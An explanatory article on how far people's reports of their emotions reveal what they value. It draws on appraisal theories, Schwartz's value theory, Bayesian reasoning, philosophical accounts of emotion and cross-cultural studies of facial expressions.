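# Emotion self-reports as evidence about what people value

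## What does it mean to treat a reported feeling as evidence of a value?

An emotion self-report is a person's own statement or rating of what they feel or felt. Psychologists collect these reports in questionnaires and phone surveys, and people use them in everyday life to work out what others care about. For example, when someone says they are proud of one thing and afraid of another, a listener infers that both matter to them. This inference is often right, but how reliable it is depends partly on unsettled questions about emotion and partly on how many other things could have led the person to say the same words.

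A colleague says, "I was angry that the meeting started late," and the listener concludes that she values punctuality. This example raises most of the difficulties in treating a reported feeling as evidence of a value.

### From the late start to the listener's conclusion

Several steps separate the colleague's value from the listener's conclusion about it. The meeting should have begun at ten but began at quarter past. The colleague evaluated this against her goals or standards, which psychologists call an appraisal. Changes in her body and an unpleasant, keyed-up feeling accompanied the appraisal. She described the feeling as "angry", where she might have chosen "tense" or "let down". A word that someone applies to a feeling, their own or another person's, is an emotion label. Later she told somebody, who must infer the value from her sentence and perhaps his own memory of the meeting.

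The inference can go wrong at every step, starting with the event. She names the late start, but she may have been annoyed that the chair walked in with a coffee and didn't apologise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) separates the target of an emotion, the particular person or thing it is about, from its propositional object, the fact it is about. Her sentence gives the fact and leaves out the target, if there was one. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) makes a similar point with three descriptions: John is angry, John is angry at a bad outcome, and John is angry at the unfair process behind the outcome. Each implies a different evaluation and different subsequent behaviour.

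According to Mauersberger, Hareli and Hess (2026), in *The effects of physical emotion intensity and perceived emotions*, anger goes with the judgment that something has blocked a goal and violated a norm, and that one has the power to respond. The blocked goal could be catching a train at five past eleven. She would then have needed this meeting to start on time but might not care whether the next one does, so the evaluation behind her anger may have little to do with punctuality.

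The feeling can also have causes outside the meeting, such as a bad night or an argument at breakfast. Some people are also quicker to anger than others. Scherer (2005), in *What are emotions?*, lists irritability among the "affect dispositions", lasting tendencies that make a person react even to slight provocation. An irritable colleague who gets angry at late meetings also gets angry at other minor annoyances, such as problems with the printer.

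Then she has to find a word for the feeling, and people say "angry" when "disappointed" would be more accurate. What she says also depends on who is listening. She may say nothing to the chair but exaggerate how bad it was to a friend who also had to wait. Nobody can check whether her report is right. Rust (2026) points out in *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States* that feelings have no agreed external ground truth, unlike the answers that memory researchers can mark right or wrong.

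The listener takes the last step, and Ong and colleagues describe two ways he can get it wrong. He may focus on features of the event that did not matter to her, for instance because lateness is an insult where he grew up. Or he may be mistaken about what she believed and wanted. Stereotypes can also affect his judgment. Mauersberger and colleagues showed people faces that ran in eleven steps from pure sadness to pure anger and asked them to call each one sad or angry. People switched from "sad" to "angry" at about 53% anger for men's faces and about 57% for women's. The gap is small and concerns faces rather than sentences, but a listener who expects anger from men and sadness from women could well interpret their reports differently too. Listeners also infer personality traits from a single reaction. Hareli and Hess, in *What emotional reactions can tell us about the nature of others*,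 found that people judged someone who met blame with anger to be more aggressive and self-confident, and less warm and gentle, than someone who met it with sadness.

### Emotion, affect and mood

None of these words has a single agreed meaning. Scherer notes that a 1981 review had already covered more than a hundred definitions of emotion. Under his own definition, which is useful here, an emotion is an episode in which most of an organism's systems change together because the organism has evaluated an event as relevant to its major concerns. The changes include the evaluation itself, bodily symptoms, a readiness to act, expression in face and voice, and the subjective feeling. A feeling is therefore one component of an emotion, and the one that a self-report mainly describes.

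Scherer's definition links emotion to concern by stipulation, since an episode that touched no major concern would not count as an emotion. What the colleague called anger may not have been an emotion in this sense. If it was, the listener can infer that it touched some major concern, but not which one.

Affect is a broader term for the general quality of feeling, which researchers describe by its valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and its arousal (activated or calm). Excitement and relaxation are both pleasant but differ in arousal. Distress is as activated as excitement, but unpleasant. Rust reports broad agreement that valence is what all these states have in common, although some textbooks use "affect" and "emotion" interchangeably.

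A mood lasts longer than an emotion, is more diffuse and usually weaker, and often has no identifiable cause. Rust cites a 1980 American psychiatric manual that compares emotions to weather and moods to climate. A colleague who has been in a foul mood since Monday may therefore sincerely blame the meeting's late start for a feeling that was there before it.

### Values and preferences

A value is something a person considers important across situations and would stand by on reflection. The best-known account comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He names ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, which is concern for the welfare of all people and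 of nature. Everyone ranks them, and the ranking matters because most actions serve some values and work against others. Pursuing one's own success, for example, tends to conflict with helping other people. The ranking is lasting but can change, as when people whose jobs give them freedom of choice come to rate self-direction more highly.

Punctuality is not one of Schwartz's ten values, and he would probably class it as a norm or an attitude, because it concerns one kind of action. Quite different values could lie behind it. The colleague might care about punctuality out of conformity, which includes not upsetting people or breaking their expectations, or out of benevolence towards those who had to wait. She might also be a senior manager who expects the room to be ready for her, which is closer to power, and Schwartz's scheme puts power opposite benevolence. A listener who correctly infers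 that she cares about punctuality has still learned little about which of the ten values explains it. He also hasn't learned how highly she ranks punctuality, such as whether she would want the meeting to start without the team member whose child is ill.

In a later summary, Schwartz (2022) calls values beliefs "linked inextricably to affect". The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of people who value independence: they become aroused when something threatens it, despair when they cannot protect it, and are happy when they can express it. Both sources start with the value and describe the feeling, but a listener has to infer the value from the feeling, and people get angry for many reasons besides a threatened value.

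The clause about reflection was added to Schwartz's definition because people can get angrier than they would endorse on reflection. By lunchtime, she may think fifteen minutes was nothing to be angry about. Schwartz observes that values rarely affect everyday decisions consciously, and that people become aware of them mostly when two values they cherish conflict. So she may not know whether she would stand by this value until somebody asks.

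A preference is a ranking of options that a person shows in choices or statements, and it may or may not express a value. A colleague may prefer meetings that start at ten sharp in the same way she prefers tea to coffee. Scherer uses "preference" for stable likes and dislikes, which he holds produce only weak feelings. If he is right, real anger at a late start is some sign that more than a preference was involved.

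### Reliability and validity

One question about any report used as a measurement is whether it is reliable. Leertouwer and Schuurman (2025), in *Reliability for single item measures*, describe reliability as consistency, meaning that measurements should not change when the thing measured has not changed. This is hard to test with feelings because they do change, so a different answer next week may be accurate. One way around the problem is to repeat a question within the same short survey and treat any difference between the two answers as error. *How do you assess the reliability of single-item ratings in ESM*, a blog post from the survey-software company m-Path, reports that by this method about 27% of the variation in a person's ratings over time is noise, or roughly 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If the colleague rates her anger at 60 on Tuesday and 65 on Thursday, she may have been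 equally angry on both days.

The other question is validity, whether the report measures what people take it to measure. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden) sets two conditions: the attribute has to exist, and differences in the attribute have to cause differences in the measurement. In the case of the late meeting, a report can be valid for her anger but not for how much she values punctuality. Suppose she dislikes the chair and gets angry whenever he is late, but never when anyone else is. Her reports are then reliable, and valid as reports of anger, but close to useless as a measure of how much she values punctuality.

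The textbook chapter *Reliability and Validity* (2018) draws on the American testing standards to explain that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score for a particular use. A questionnaire with items such as "People say I talk too loudly" might measure loudness well, but using it to pick out good telemarketers would require separate evidence.

The condition that the attribute must exist raises the main dispute in the study of emotion. According to basic emotion theory, words such as "anger" and "fear" name distinct, evolved states that all humans share. According to the theory of constructed emotion, they name categories that people learn, largely from their culture, and that the brain uses to make an emotion out of bodily feeling.

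### How far the report should move the listener

An observation supports one hypothesis over another when it is more probable if the first is true than if the second is. The ratio of those two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the support is. This is the law of likelihood, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* sets out in full. To decide how much to believe the hypothesis, the listener also needs a prior, the probability he gave it before hearing the report.

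The following numbers are purely illustrative. Say that the listener starts with a probability of 0.3 that his colleague values punctuality. If she does, the chance that she would make the angry report is 0.6. If she does not, it is 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 3, and Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

The report has moved him from thinking it unlikely to thinking it slightly more likely than not. Now suppose he remembers that she was tired that day or had some other grievance. Her words are the same and she may have been just as angry, but the second probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The ratio drops to 1.5 and the result to 0.18 / 0.46, or about 0.39. Tiredness would presumably raise the first probability a little too, but even if it rose from 0.6 to 0.7, the result would be only 0.43.

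The strength of a report as evidence depends only on the ratio between the chance that she would make it if she values punctuality and the chance if she doesn't. A reserved colleague might report anger a tenth as often in either case, with chances of 0.06 and 0.02, and the listener would still end at 0.56. Silence is also evidence, since on the original numbers, if the meeting starts late and she reports no anger, the probability that she values punctuality falls from 0.3 to about 0.18.

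The second number, the chance that she would report anger if she did not value punctuality, is harder to estimate because it covers many situations. She may be tired, have a train to catch, dislike the chairperson, or have nothing wrong at all. The number is an average over these situations, weighted by how common each one is. Suppose a quarter of the people who do not care about punctuality are tired or aggrieved on a given day and have a 0.5 chance of reporting anger, while the rest have a 0.1 chance. The average is then 0.2. If three quarters are tired or aggrieved, it is 0.4. A listener who never considers these alternatives in effect sets the number close to zero, and will be far too confident that she values punctuality.

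Repeated reports add less evidence than one might expect. Two angry reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the listener's probability that she values punctuality from 0.3 to about 0.79, but only if the reports are independent given whether she values it. If she is irritable, or has a standing quarrel with the chair, the same cause produces both reports and the second adds little. Learning that she stays calm when the projector fails and the room is double-booked would be more informative, since that makes general irritability a poor explanation.

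Ong and colleagues write the listener's reasoning in the same form, under the name "reverse appraisal". Let *b* and *d* be a person's beliefs and desires, *o* the outcome of an event and *e* the emotion. Then

P(*b*, *d* | *e*, *o*) ∝ P(*e* | *b*, *d*, *o*) × P(*b*, *d*)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". In practice nobody observes the emotion directly, only an expression of it, so their fuller version adds the probability of the expression given each possible emotion and sums over the emotions. A spoken report can take the place of the expression. The 0.6 in the example then breaks up into, say, a 0.75 chance that a person who values punctuality would be angry and a 0.8 chance that, being angry, she would say so.

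People seem to reason roughly like this. Ong and colleagues describe an experiment by Wu and others in which participants read about someone who put white powder in a colleague's coffee, then learned whether the colleague lived or died and how the person who added the powder reacted, for example with surprise. Participants then judged whether that person had thought the powder was sugar or poison, and whether she had meant harm. A Bayesian model tracked their answers accurately, which is evidence that people reason coherently from their assumptions about emotion, even though those assumptions can be false.

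Designers of AI systems care about this because they are building systems that interpret people's feelings. The conversational agent in *PAIR* (2026) estimates what its users feel and what caused the feeling, and *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) instructs a model to state which "goal, need, or attachment" of a person an event touches. Such systems need examples to learn from, but *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) points out that large collections of emotional speech and video are typically labelled only with the emotions that observers named, and that observers agree with one another more than they agree with the person who had the feeling. A model trained on those labels learns what a listener would have concluded about the colleague, which may not be what she felt.

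## Why would an emotion reveal what someone values?

A listener can learn about a colleague's values from her anger only if her emotions depend on what matters to her. According to appraisal theories, they do, because people constantly evaluate what is happening around them against their own concerns, and emotions arise from those evaluations. *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions* (Ortony, 2025) illustrates this with the 2022 World Cup final, which Argentina won on penalties. Both teams saw the same last kick, but the Argentinians had wanted it to go in and the French had not, so one side felt joy and the other disappointment. A spectator who knew nothing about football could have inferred what each side wanted from the players' reactions.

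### Goals, standards and tastes

The example fits the OCC model, which Ortony, Clore and Collins present in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*. The model classifies emotions by what the person is attending to: an event, someone's responsibility for an event, or an object. People judge events by their goals, actions by their standards and objects by their tastes. Joy and distress are reactions to events, pride and shame to one's own actions, and love and hate to objects. In the original model, anger combines displeasure at an event with disapproval of whoever caused it, much like the combination of a blocked goal and a violated norm that Mauersberger and colleagues describe.

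On this view, an emotion requires an evaluation. Ortony thinks it makes no sense to say that someone has an emotion about something they are indifferent to. He imagines a person of modest means who is about to lose a bet. She doesn't care and feels nothing if the stake is a dollar, but she is anxious if it is five hundred dollars. Somewhere in between, the loss matters enough to cross what the OCC model calls an emotion threshold, which varies by person and occasion.

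This is partly a matter of definition. Ortony says he is proposing criteria for what should count as an emotion, as astronomers did for planets when they reclassified Pluto. His criteria, like Scherer's definition, leave open whether what the colleague called anger was an emotion.

On this model, an emotion can reveal what someone cares about even when it rests on a mistake. Ortony describes a young man who is proud of having saved a child from drowning, and then learns that the child was never in danger. He no longer has anything to be proud of, but his pride was still good evidence that he cared about saving the child, or perhaps about being the sort of person who would.

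Goals, such as catching a train, go away once people achieve them. Standards, such as wanting people to tell the truth, are more stable, so an emotion that depends on a standard is better evidence of a value than one that depends on a goal. Ortony describes standards as dormant wants that people are mostly unaware of. He gives the example of sports fans who are embarrassed by their team, often less because it lost than because it should have played better.

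Ortony expects the intensity of an emotion to depend heavily on how much its object matters to the person, but almost never on that alone. So a listener cannot reliably rank someone's values by how upset that person gets about each one.

### The dropped coffee

Luo, Dastani and colleagues (2023), in *What Do You Care About*, turned the OCC model into a procedure that a robot could follow to infer its user's values. Their three-page paper sets out the method but does not test it on anyone. It defines joy as follows:

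joyᵢ(*a*, *v*) ≝ Bᵢ(*v* ∧ ⟨−*a*⟩¬*v*) ∧ Valᵢ(*v*)

Here *i* is a person, *a* is an action and *v* is a simple statement such as "I have ice cream". Bᵢ means that the person believes what follows, Valᵢ(*v*) means that the person values *v*, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⟨−*a*⟩ refers to the moment before the action. In words, someone is joyful about *v* after an action if and only if she believes that *v* is true now and was not true before the action, and she values *v*. If a robot knows that its user is joyful about having ice cream after buying some, it can infer from the definition that the user values having ice cream.

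Often, though, the robot knows what happened and how the user reacted, but not which consequence the reaction was about. Luo and colleagues call this an "incomplete emotion", and define the joyful kind like this:

ijoyᵢ(*a*) ≝ ⋁ over all *v* in *L* of (Bᵢ(*v* ∧ ⟨−*a*⟩¬*v*) ∧ Valᵢ(*v*))

The large ⋁ means "or". At least one *v* in *L*, a finite list of possible values, fits the definition of joy, but the robot does not know which.

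Their main example involves distress, which is presumably the reverse of joy, in that something the person values was true before the action and is false after it. A user drops a cup of coffee and is distressed, so the robot can infer that she cares about the cup or the coffee. Later she drops an empty cup and is not distressed, so the robot infers that she does not care about the cup and must have been distressed about the coffee.

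To reach this conclusion, the robot uses formal argumentation, a method for deciding which of several conflicting arguments to accept. After the first accident it has two arguments. One is that dropping a cup usually breaks it, so she values the cup. The other is that dropping a full cup usually spills the coffee, so she values the coffee. Each attacks the other, because the model allows only one value per emotion. The robot accepts any argument that nothing attacks, discards whatever that argument attacks, and repeats the process with what remains. At first, it can accept neither argument. The empty cup adds a third, which Luo and colleagues call a blocking argument. Dropping a cup usually breaks it, and she was not distressed, so she does not value the cup. Nothing attacks this argument, so the robot accepts it and discards the argument for the cup, which leaves the argument for the coffee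 unopposed.

The reasoning is valid, but it depends on the robot having considered the right explanation. Perhaps she was worried about a white carpet. An empty cup doesn't stain a carpet, so that worry would explain both of her reactions too, and a robot that had considered only the cup and the coffee would wrongly conclude that she cared about the coffee.

The model also assumes that the robot knows which action caused the emotion and has identified the emotion correctly, which are two of the hardest parts of the problem in practice. In the model, she cannot be distressed about the cup and the coffee at once. The model also treats her calm as proof that she doesn't value the second cup, although the cup may have survived the fall, or she may have liked it a little but not enough to cross Ortony's threshold. In terms of the likelihood ratio, her calm is evidence that she doesn't care about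 the cup, but its strength depends on how often people who care about a cup stay calm when they drop it.

The robot learns a preference, which is not quite a value either. Wanting the coffee one has just made could pass within hours. Luo and colleagues describe values as "similar to goals and desires", and in their model a person either has a value or lacks it, with no ranking. They suggest extending the model to rankings of values in future work.

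### Emotions as perceptions of value

According to *Emotional Self Dissonance* (2026), many philosophical accounts hold that emotions are experiences of something mattering, and that they reflect what a person already cares about. The accounts differ over what kind of experience this is. Tappolet (2025), in *Foundations of Emotion*, contrasts theories on which emotions are judgments with theories on which they are perceptions. On a judgment theory, being angry with someone is judging that they have wronged you. On a perceptual theory, which Tappolet has defended, it is more like seeing the wrong. Milona (2021) gives the example of pride, which on this approach involves an experience of one's own achievement. One argument for the perceptual view is that mice and sparrows feel fear but probably lack the concept of danger they would need to judge something dangerous.

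Döring (2007), in *Seeing What to Do*, argues that emotions can justify judgments without inference, in the way that seeing a banana justifies believing there is a banana. Someone who is indignant at the harsh punishment of a toddler sees it as unjust without having reasoned her way to that view. Döring adds that emotions motivate people, which would explain how people can do the right thing because they see that it is right.

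These theories are mainly about whether people can learn about the world from their emotions, such as whether the punishment really is unjust. The listener wants to learn about the person. In *Emotions and Motivation*, Helm connects the two with the example of being angry at his children for tracking mud into the house. The children are the target of his anger. Anger presents its target as offensive, and philosophers call this characteristic evaluation the emotion's formal object. But the mud is offensive only because he cares about having a clean house, which Helm calls the focus of the emotion. The listener at the late meeting knows the formal object from the word "angry" and is trying to find the focus.

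Helm thinks a single emotion cannot establish the focus. If he is angry about the mud because he cares about a clean house, he should also worry about whether he can clean it up before the dinner guests arrive, be relieved if he manages it and be embarrassed if he doesn't. He should also want to prevent it next time, perhaps by buying a doormat. On his view, caring about something just is having it as the focus of a pattern of emotions and desires like this, and in people the pattern also includes judgments. Someone can care despite an occasional gap in the pattern, but someone who hardly ever notices that the house is dirty does not care about having it clean.

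The listener can therefore look for other emotions too. If his colleague values punctuality, she should also be embarrassed when she is late and relieved when a meeting she was worried about starts on time. If she strolls in ten minutes late on Thursday without a word, her anger on Tuesday was probably about something else.

One objection to Helm's account is that it is circular, because caring about something consists of having certain emotions, but also determines whether those emotions are warranted. Helm accepts the circle but denies that it is vicious, since he thinks neither the caring nor the emotions come first. His account makes emotions more direct evidence than Ortony's does, because it treats an emotion as part of caring about something, while Ortony treats it as a sign of caring.

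### Edelman's method

A practical version of the same idea comes from Joe Edelman, a co-founder of the Meaning Alignment Institute, which later built a chatbot to elicit people's values. *Emotions, Values, and Wisdom*, from his Values-Based Data Science & Design teaching material, starts from the claim that every feeling is a reminder of something important. In this account, anger is a sign that something stands in the way of what matters to the person, fear that something threatens it, shame that she has not been living up to it, and confusion that she lacks a clear idea of it.

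A negative feeling, on this account, usually comes from a conflict between two values. Someone trying to be effective may forget that she also wanted to be kind, and feel embarrassed when she notices. The method has four steps: feel the emotion, appreciate what is important behind it, grapple with the conflict, and reconcile the values. Students begin with a worksheet and then practise with a patient listener. According to Values-Based Data Science & Design, trained students can identify the value behind an emotion in 10 or 20 seconds.

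The material includes no data on how often people arrive at the right values, and it warns that beginners who don't understand what a value is will probably not find a genuine one. It also includes states that Ortony would not count as emotions, such as confusion, which he calls a feeling. Its longest example shows why the first answer may not last. The narrator used to value being liked, but felt embarrassed at how tense and fake this had made him, and decided to be authentic and caring instead. His earlier feelings about being liked were presumably sincere, and anyone who inferred from them that he valued being liked would have been correct at the time, even though he would not stand by that value on reflection.

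The philosopher Michael Brady explains why reflecting on a feeling might help. According to *Emotional Insight*, Monteleone's review of Brady's 2013 book of the same name, Brady thinks that an emotion begins with a fast, rough evaluation and then holds the person's attention, which prompts her to look for reasons that would justify the evaluation. Someone who is afraid of a lion, for example, looks at it more closely and notices its claws and teeth, which are her reasons for believing that it is dangerous. Until she finds those reasons, her fear only stands in for them, and afterwards it adds nothing. *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* defends the opposing view that an emotion can itself be a reason for the corresponding belief about value.

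Even if Brady is right about the lion, the listener's inference can still hold, because fear can be good evidence that the frightened person cares about not being eaten even when it is poor evidence of danger. But his account affects how far to trust the explanation that comes with a report. When the colleague says she was angry *because* the meeting started late, she may have found that reason by searching for one after she was already angry. Brady accepts that people who can't find a genuine reason tend to invent one. Monteleone thinks the problem is worse, because an angry person may have no interest in the truth. He describes dangerous drivers who get furious when somebody honks at them. Their anger shifts the blame to the other driver, and if they search for reasons, they will mostly find more things the other driver did wrong. Their anger seems to show that they care about considerate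 driving, when they were actually protecting their self-esteem.

### Phobias, moods, envy and calm

A man on a plane that is about to take off has come to believe that nothing bad will happen, but he is still terrified. Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists against the person's own judgment. Tappolet regards such emotions as a serious difficulty for judgment theories, since the man would have to judge both that he is in danger and that he isn't. Defenders of perceptual theories can compare his fear to an optical illusion in which two lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. Laasik, in *Recalcitrant Emotions*, describes the clash as one between different strands of evidence, which can conflict without the person contradicting himself. Helm objects that seeing an illusion isn't irrational, whereas there does seem to be something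 irrational about the fear. Another difference is that people can gradually unlearn a fear but don't learn to see the lines as equal.

His fear of the flight does show that he cares about staying alive, but the listener learns very little from that because almost everybody does. He is unusual in how dangerous the flight feels to him, so the fear doesn't show that he cares about safety more than most people do, or more than he cares about seeing the family he is flying to visit.

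When an emotion conflicts with a person's judgment, sometimes the judgment is wrong. Helm imagines walking down an unfamiliar street late at night, telling himself that he is perfectly safe but feeling afraid anyway. The fear may be the better guide, and his judgment may be wishful thinking. So the listener can't assume that people's considered opinions are always more reliable than their feelings, or the reverse.

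Moods are a different problem, because they aren't about anything in particular. Ortony would say that a person who reports being sad about things in general is reporting a mood, so there is no specific object for her to care about. This counts against Edelman's claim that every feeling points to something important, unless the "something" can be as vague as life going badly. Moods also lower the threshold for emotions that match them. If the colleague was already irritable, her anger may have been about the late start even if she didn't care about it very much. Ortony points out that many emotions have no corresponding mood. For example, nobody is in a proud or relieved mood. This suggests reports of pride and relief are somewhat safer to interpret than reports of sadness or irritation.

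Envy is a harder case. A woman might envy a friend's promotion and be ashamed of herself because she thinks job titles are silly. By Ortony's criterion, the promotion matters to her, but her shame also reveals a standard that her envy violates. If a value is something a person would stand by on reflection, her shame is better evidence of what she values, although her envy may well better predict whether she applies for the next senior post. Helm thinks that when a person's emotions and judgments don't generally agree, there may be no clear fact about what really matters to them.

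She might instead deny feeling envious at all. Ortony discusses a similar case, in which John seems obviously jealous to everyone else but won't admit it. He holds that people are necessarily aware of their emotions, so if John is not aware of any jealousy, he is not jealous yet, even if he acts as if he were. Ortony acknowledges that some will find this contentious. On his view, observers can be wrong about John's emotion even if they are right about everything else, including his situation and behavior.

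The last case is a value without any feeling. Someone gives a tenth of her salary to charity by standing order and feels nothing when the payment goes out. Helm finds it hard to make sense of a person who cares about something but feels nothing no matter what happens to it. Her calm on payday is no evidence against her caring, because nothing has gone well or badly. Equal calm on reading that the charity's director had stolen the money would be much stronger evidence that she doesn't care. The robot in the coffee example draws its conclusion from a single calm reaction, and Helm would probably want to see several.

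### Feelings against words

When someone's feelings conflict with what he says he values, many people trust the feelings. A philosopher tested this in a small unpublished survey of undergraduates in an introductory philosophy class. The students read about Fred, who tells his fraternity brothers that there is nothing wrong with smoking marijuana but is disgusted when he sees them do it. He smokes some himself to prove that he means what he says, and afterwards feels terribly ashamed. When asked which was more likely, 68.4% of the students said that Fred really thinks smoking marijuana is wrong, and the rest said that he thinks it is acceptable but feels bad about it.

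Another group of about twenty read about Frank, who says that smoking marijuana is wrong but feels no anger or disgust when his fraternity brothers do it. He smokes some when they are out and feels no shame. This time 89.5% said that Frank really thinks smoking marijuana is acceptable.

The philosopher lists four limitations. People may distrust self-reports in general, whatever the person feels. The answers were far from unanimous. The survey cannot show whether people treat feelings as evidence of a moral view or as part of the view itself. And ordinary people's beliefs about moral judgment may be wrong.

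The result for Fred could also be due to chance. The percentages match 13 of 19 people for Fred and 17 of 19 for Frank, and if 19 people guessed at random, they would split at least as unevenly as 13 to 6 about one time in six. The result for Frank is much less likely to be chance, but it is harder to interpret. Frank secretly does what he says is wrong, so the students may have been judging him by his behaviour and not by his lack of shame. Fred's behaviour agrees with his words, so his story is a better test of feelings alone, but its result is weaker.

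Whether the students were right depends partly on how closely emotion and moral judgment are connected. Some philosophers, called sentimentalists, think that moral judgments consist at least partly of emotions, in which case Fred's disgust would be strong evidence that he disapproves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) describes Joshua May's objection that inducing an unrelated emotion, such as disgust at a foul smell, changes people's moral judgments only slightly. It replies that the sentimentalists' main evidence is instead that people condemn the same kinds of things that independently make them angry or disgusted. But it also notes that people do not think everything that makes them angry is morally wrong. Similarly, Fred may simply dislike the smell.

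## Do people everywhere express and recognise the same emotions?

The students who read about Fred had little more than the words "disgusted" and "ashamed" to go on. If such words name evolved states that everyone shares, a listener anywhere knows roughly what kind of state a speaker is reporting. Otherwise, the listener may take the word to mean a state that he knows but the speaker never had. Researchers have tested whether people share these states mostly by using faces, because photographs don't need to be translated.

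### Basic emotion theory

Charles Darwin argued in 1872 that people have the same main expressions all over the world. *The Universality of Emotion* (Irish, 2025) traces the modern version of this idea to the psychologist Silvan Tomkins, who proposed in the 1960s that people are born with nine "affect programs". Each is a structure deep in the brain that, when triggered, sets off a pattern of bodily changes, motivation and behaviour, including a particular facial expression.

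Tomkins's students Paul Ekman and Carroll Izard looked for evidence, and Ekman became the main proponent of basic emotion theory. On this theory, a small number of emotions evolved because they helped our ancestors deal with recurring situations. Each emotion has its own effects on the body, brain and behaviour, and produces a typical facial expression that people everywhere can recognise. Izard did not call himself a basic emotion theorist but agreed that there are distinct, universal emotions. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp instead studied the brains of mammals, where he identified seven emotional circuits, so evidence about human faces bears only indirectly on his claim.

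| Theorist | Proposed universal emotions or circuits |
|---|---|
| Tomkins | interest, enjoyment, surprise, distress, fear, anger, shame, disgust, "dissmell" (the reaction to a bad smell) |
| Ekman | happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust, surprise |
| Izard | interest, joy, surprise, sadness, anger, disgust, contempt, self-hostility, fear, shame, shyness, guilt |
| Panksepp | seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic, play |

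If rage counts as anger, then anger and fear are the only entries on all four lists. Pride is on none of them.

Basic emotion theorists do not expect every angry person to scowl. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) explains that the theory's supporters propose a typical face for each emotion and attribute large departures from it to other causes, such as display rules, which are a culture's norms about who may show which feelings to whom. An employee who is furious with her boss might smile because of such a rule. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because someone who doesn't scowl may not be angry or may be hiding it.

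The theory has also grown to cover more emotions and more kinds of signal. Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, in *Debate*, accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they look beyond the face for signals in the voice, gaze, head movements, posture and touch. In 2019 Dacher Keltner, Alan Cowen and two others put the number of distinct expressions at more than 20, including pride, embarrassment, awe and sympathy. This is a more believable account of how people show their feelings, but most of the evidence comes from photographs of posed faces, which can test only a small part of it.

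### The Fore, the Himba and the Trobriand Islanders

In 1971 Ekman and Wallace Friesen published a study of the Fore, a people of the New Guinea highlands who had had little contact with Westerners. They told 189 adults and 130 children a short story about each emotion and asked them to pick the matching face from two or three photographs. Barrett and colleagues class the result as strong support for the theory. Their standard for strong support is that more than 70% of answers match the prediction for at least one emotion besides happiness, and that people do not also apply the same label to other faces.

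Until 2008, according to Barrett and colleagues, claims that everyone recognises the six emotions rested largely on three articles about four groups of people. Accounts of the early research also conflict. Ekman described participants as choosing from a list, but Richard Sorenson, who took part in the research, later described what seem to be the same results as participants naming the faces in their own words. Sorenson also reported that when someone said of a face "she is just looking" or "he is stupid", the researchers asked for an emotion word instead. By his account, when 100 Fore named the faces freely, their answers did not support the theory that people everywhere recognise the same emotions.

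In a 2014 study, Maria Gendron and colleagues avoided emotion words by asking the Himba, a people in Namibia, to sort photographs of faces into piles. The university textbook chapter *Chapter 9: Anger* reports that Americans put the scowling faces together but the Himba did not. The Himba could tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones, though apparently not activated faces from calm ones. Some described a face as an action, such as "looking" for someone with wide eyes. Anthropologists have found that people in some societies assume they cannot know what is in another person's mind, and Barrett and colleagues suggest that the Himba are among them. Asking such people what a stranger feels may require a guess that they would not normally make.

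Carlos Crivelli and colleagues found an even bigger difference in 2016 among young people in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea. When asked which photograph showed anger, 91% of Spaniards but only 7% of Trobrianders chose the scowl. According to *Chapter 9: Anger*, 30% of the Trobrianders chose the wide-eyed, gasping face that basic emotion theorists assign to fear, and most of the others chose the wrinkled nose, the smile or the pout. Between 18% and 26% of Mwani children in Mozambique chose the scowl.

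The gasping face may mean something else in the Trobriand Islands. In other studies, Trobrianders took it as a sign that someone was about to attack, and Barrett and colleagues report a similar reading among the Maori of New Zealand. Ekman had also photographed the Fore going about their day and labelled their faces using what he knew of each situation. When Trobrianders saw these photographs, they chose his labels no more often than chance would predict.

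Some later results support the theory more. People in Burkina Faso matched words to faces better than chance, though only weakly for anger and fear. When the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, described the scowling face in their own words, 65% of their answers were "anger" or something close to it. However, they often used the same word for the frown, the wrinkled nose and the gasp, so the word alone does not identify which of these faces they were describing.

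There is less evidence about voices. Irish cites research suggesting that people recognise emotions across cultures from wordless sounds and posture. But Barrett and colleagues judged the support weak in a study where 23 Shuar people in Ecuador matched voices to faces. The participants were working in Spanish, their second language.

### How a list of words raises agreement

Most studies outside remote societies find much more agreement than this. In 2002 Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady combined 87 experiments with more than 22,000 participants from over 20 cultures. People judging faces from their own culture gave the expected answer about 93% of the time for happiness and 72% for fear. For faces from other cultures, the figures were 88% and 58%. In all but four of the experiments, though, participants chose from answers the researchers supplied.

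Agreement falls when people supply their own words. Ramprakash Srinivasan and Aleix Martinez asked speakers of six languages, including English, Mandarin and Arabic, to label facial expressions collected from the internet. For the faces closest to those in basic emotion theory, the expected word or a synonym made up 49% of answers for happiness, 40% for anger and 25% for disgust. The older experiments used different photographs, so letting people choose their own words may not explain the whole drop.

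A short list of emotion words can raise agreement by leaving out answers people would otherwise give. Someone who thinks a scowling man looks puzzled will probably call him angry if "puzzled" is not an option. Participants can also choose a word because they have already used the others, and they may learn the intended pairs as the same faces and words are repeated. Researchers have even made up emotions and signals to go with them, and obtained apparent evidence that these expressions were universal.

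Another weakness is that happiness is often the only pleasant emotion on the list. A participant who can only tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones will always match a story about anger to a scowl rather than a smile, but she will be right only half the time when the choice is between a scowl and a frown. She will also always match a smile to "happy" if the other words are all unpleasant, which could explain why participants do so well on happiness.

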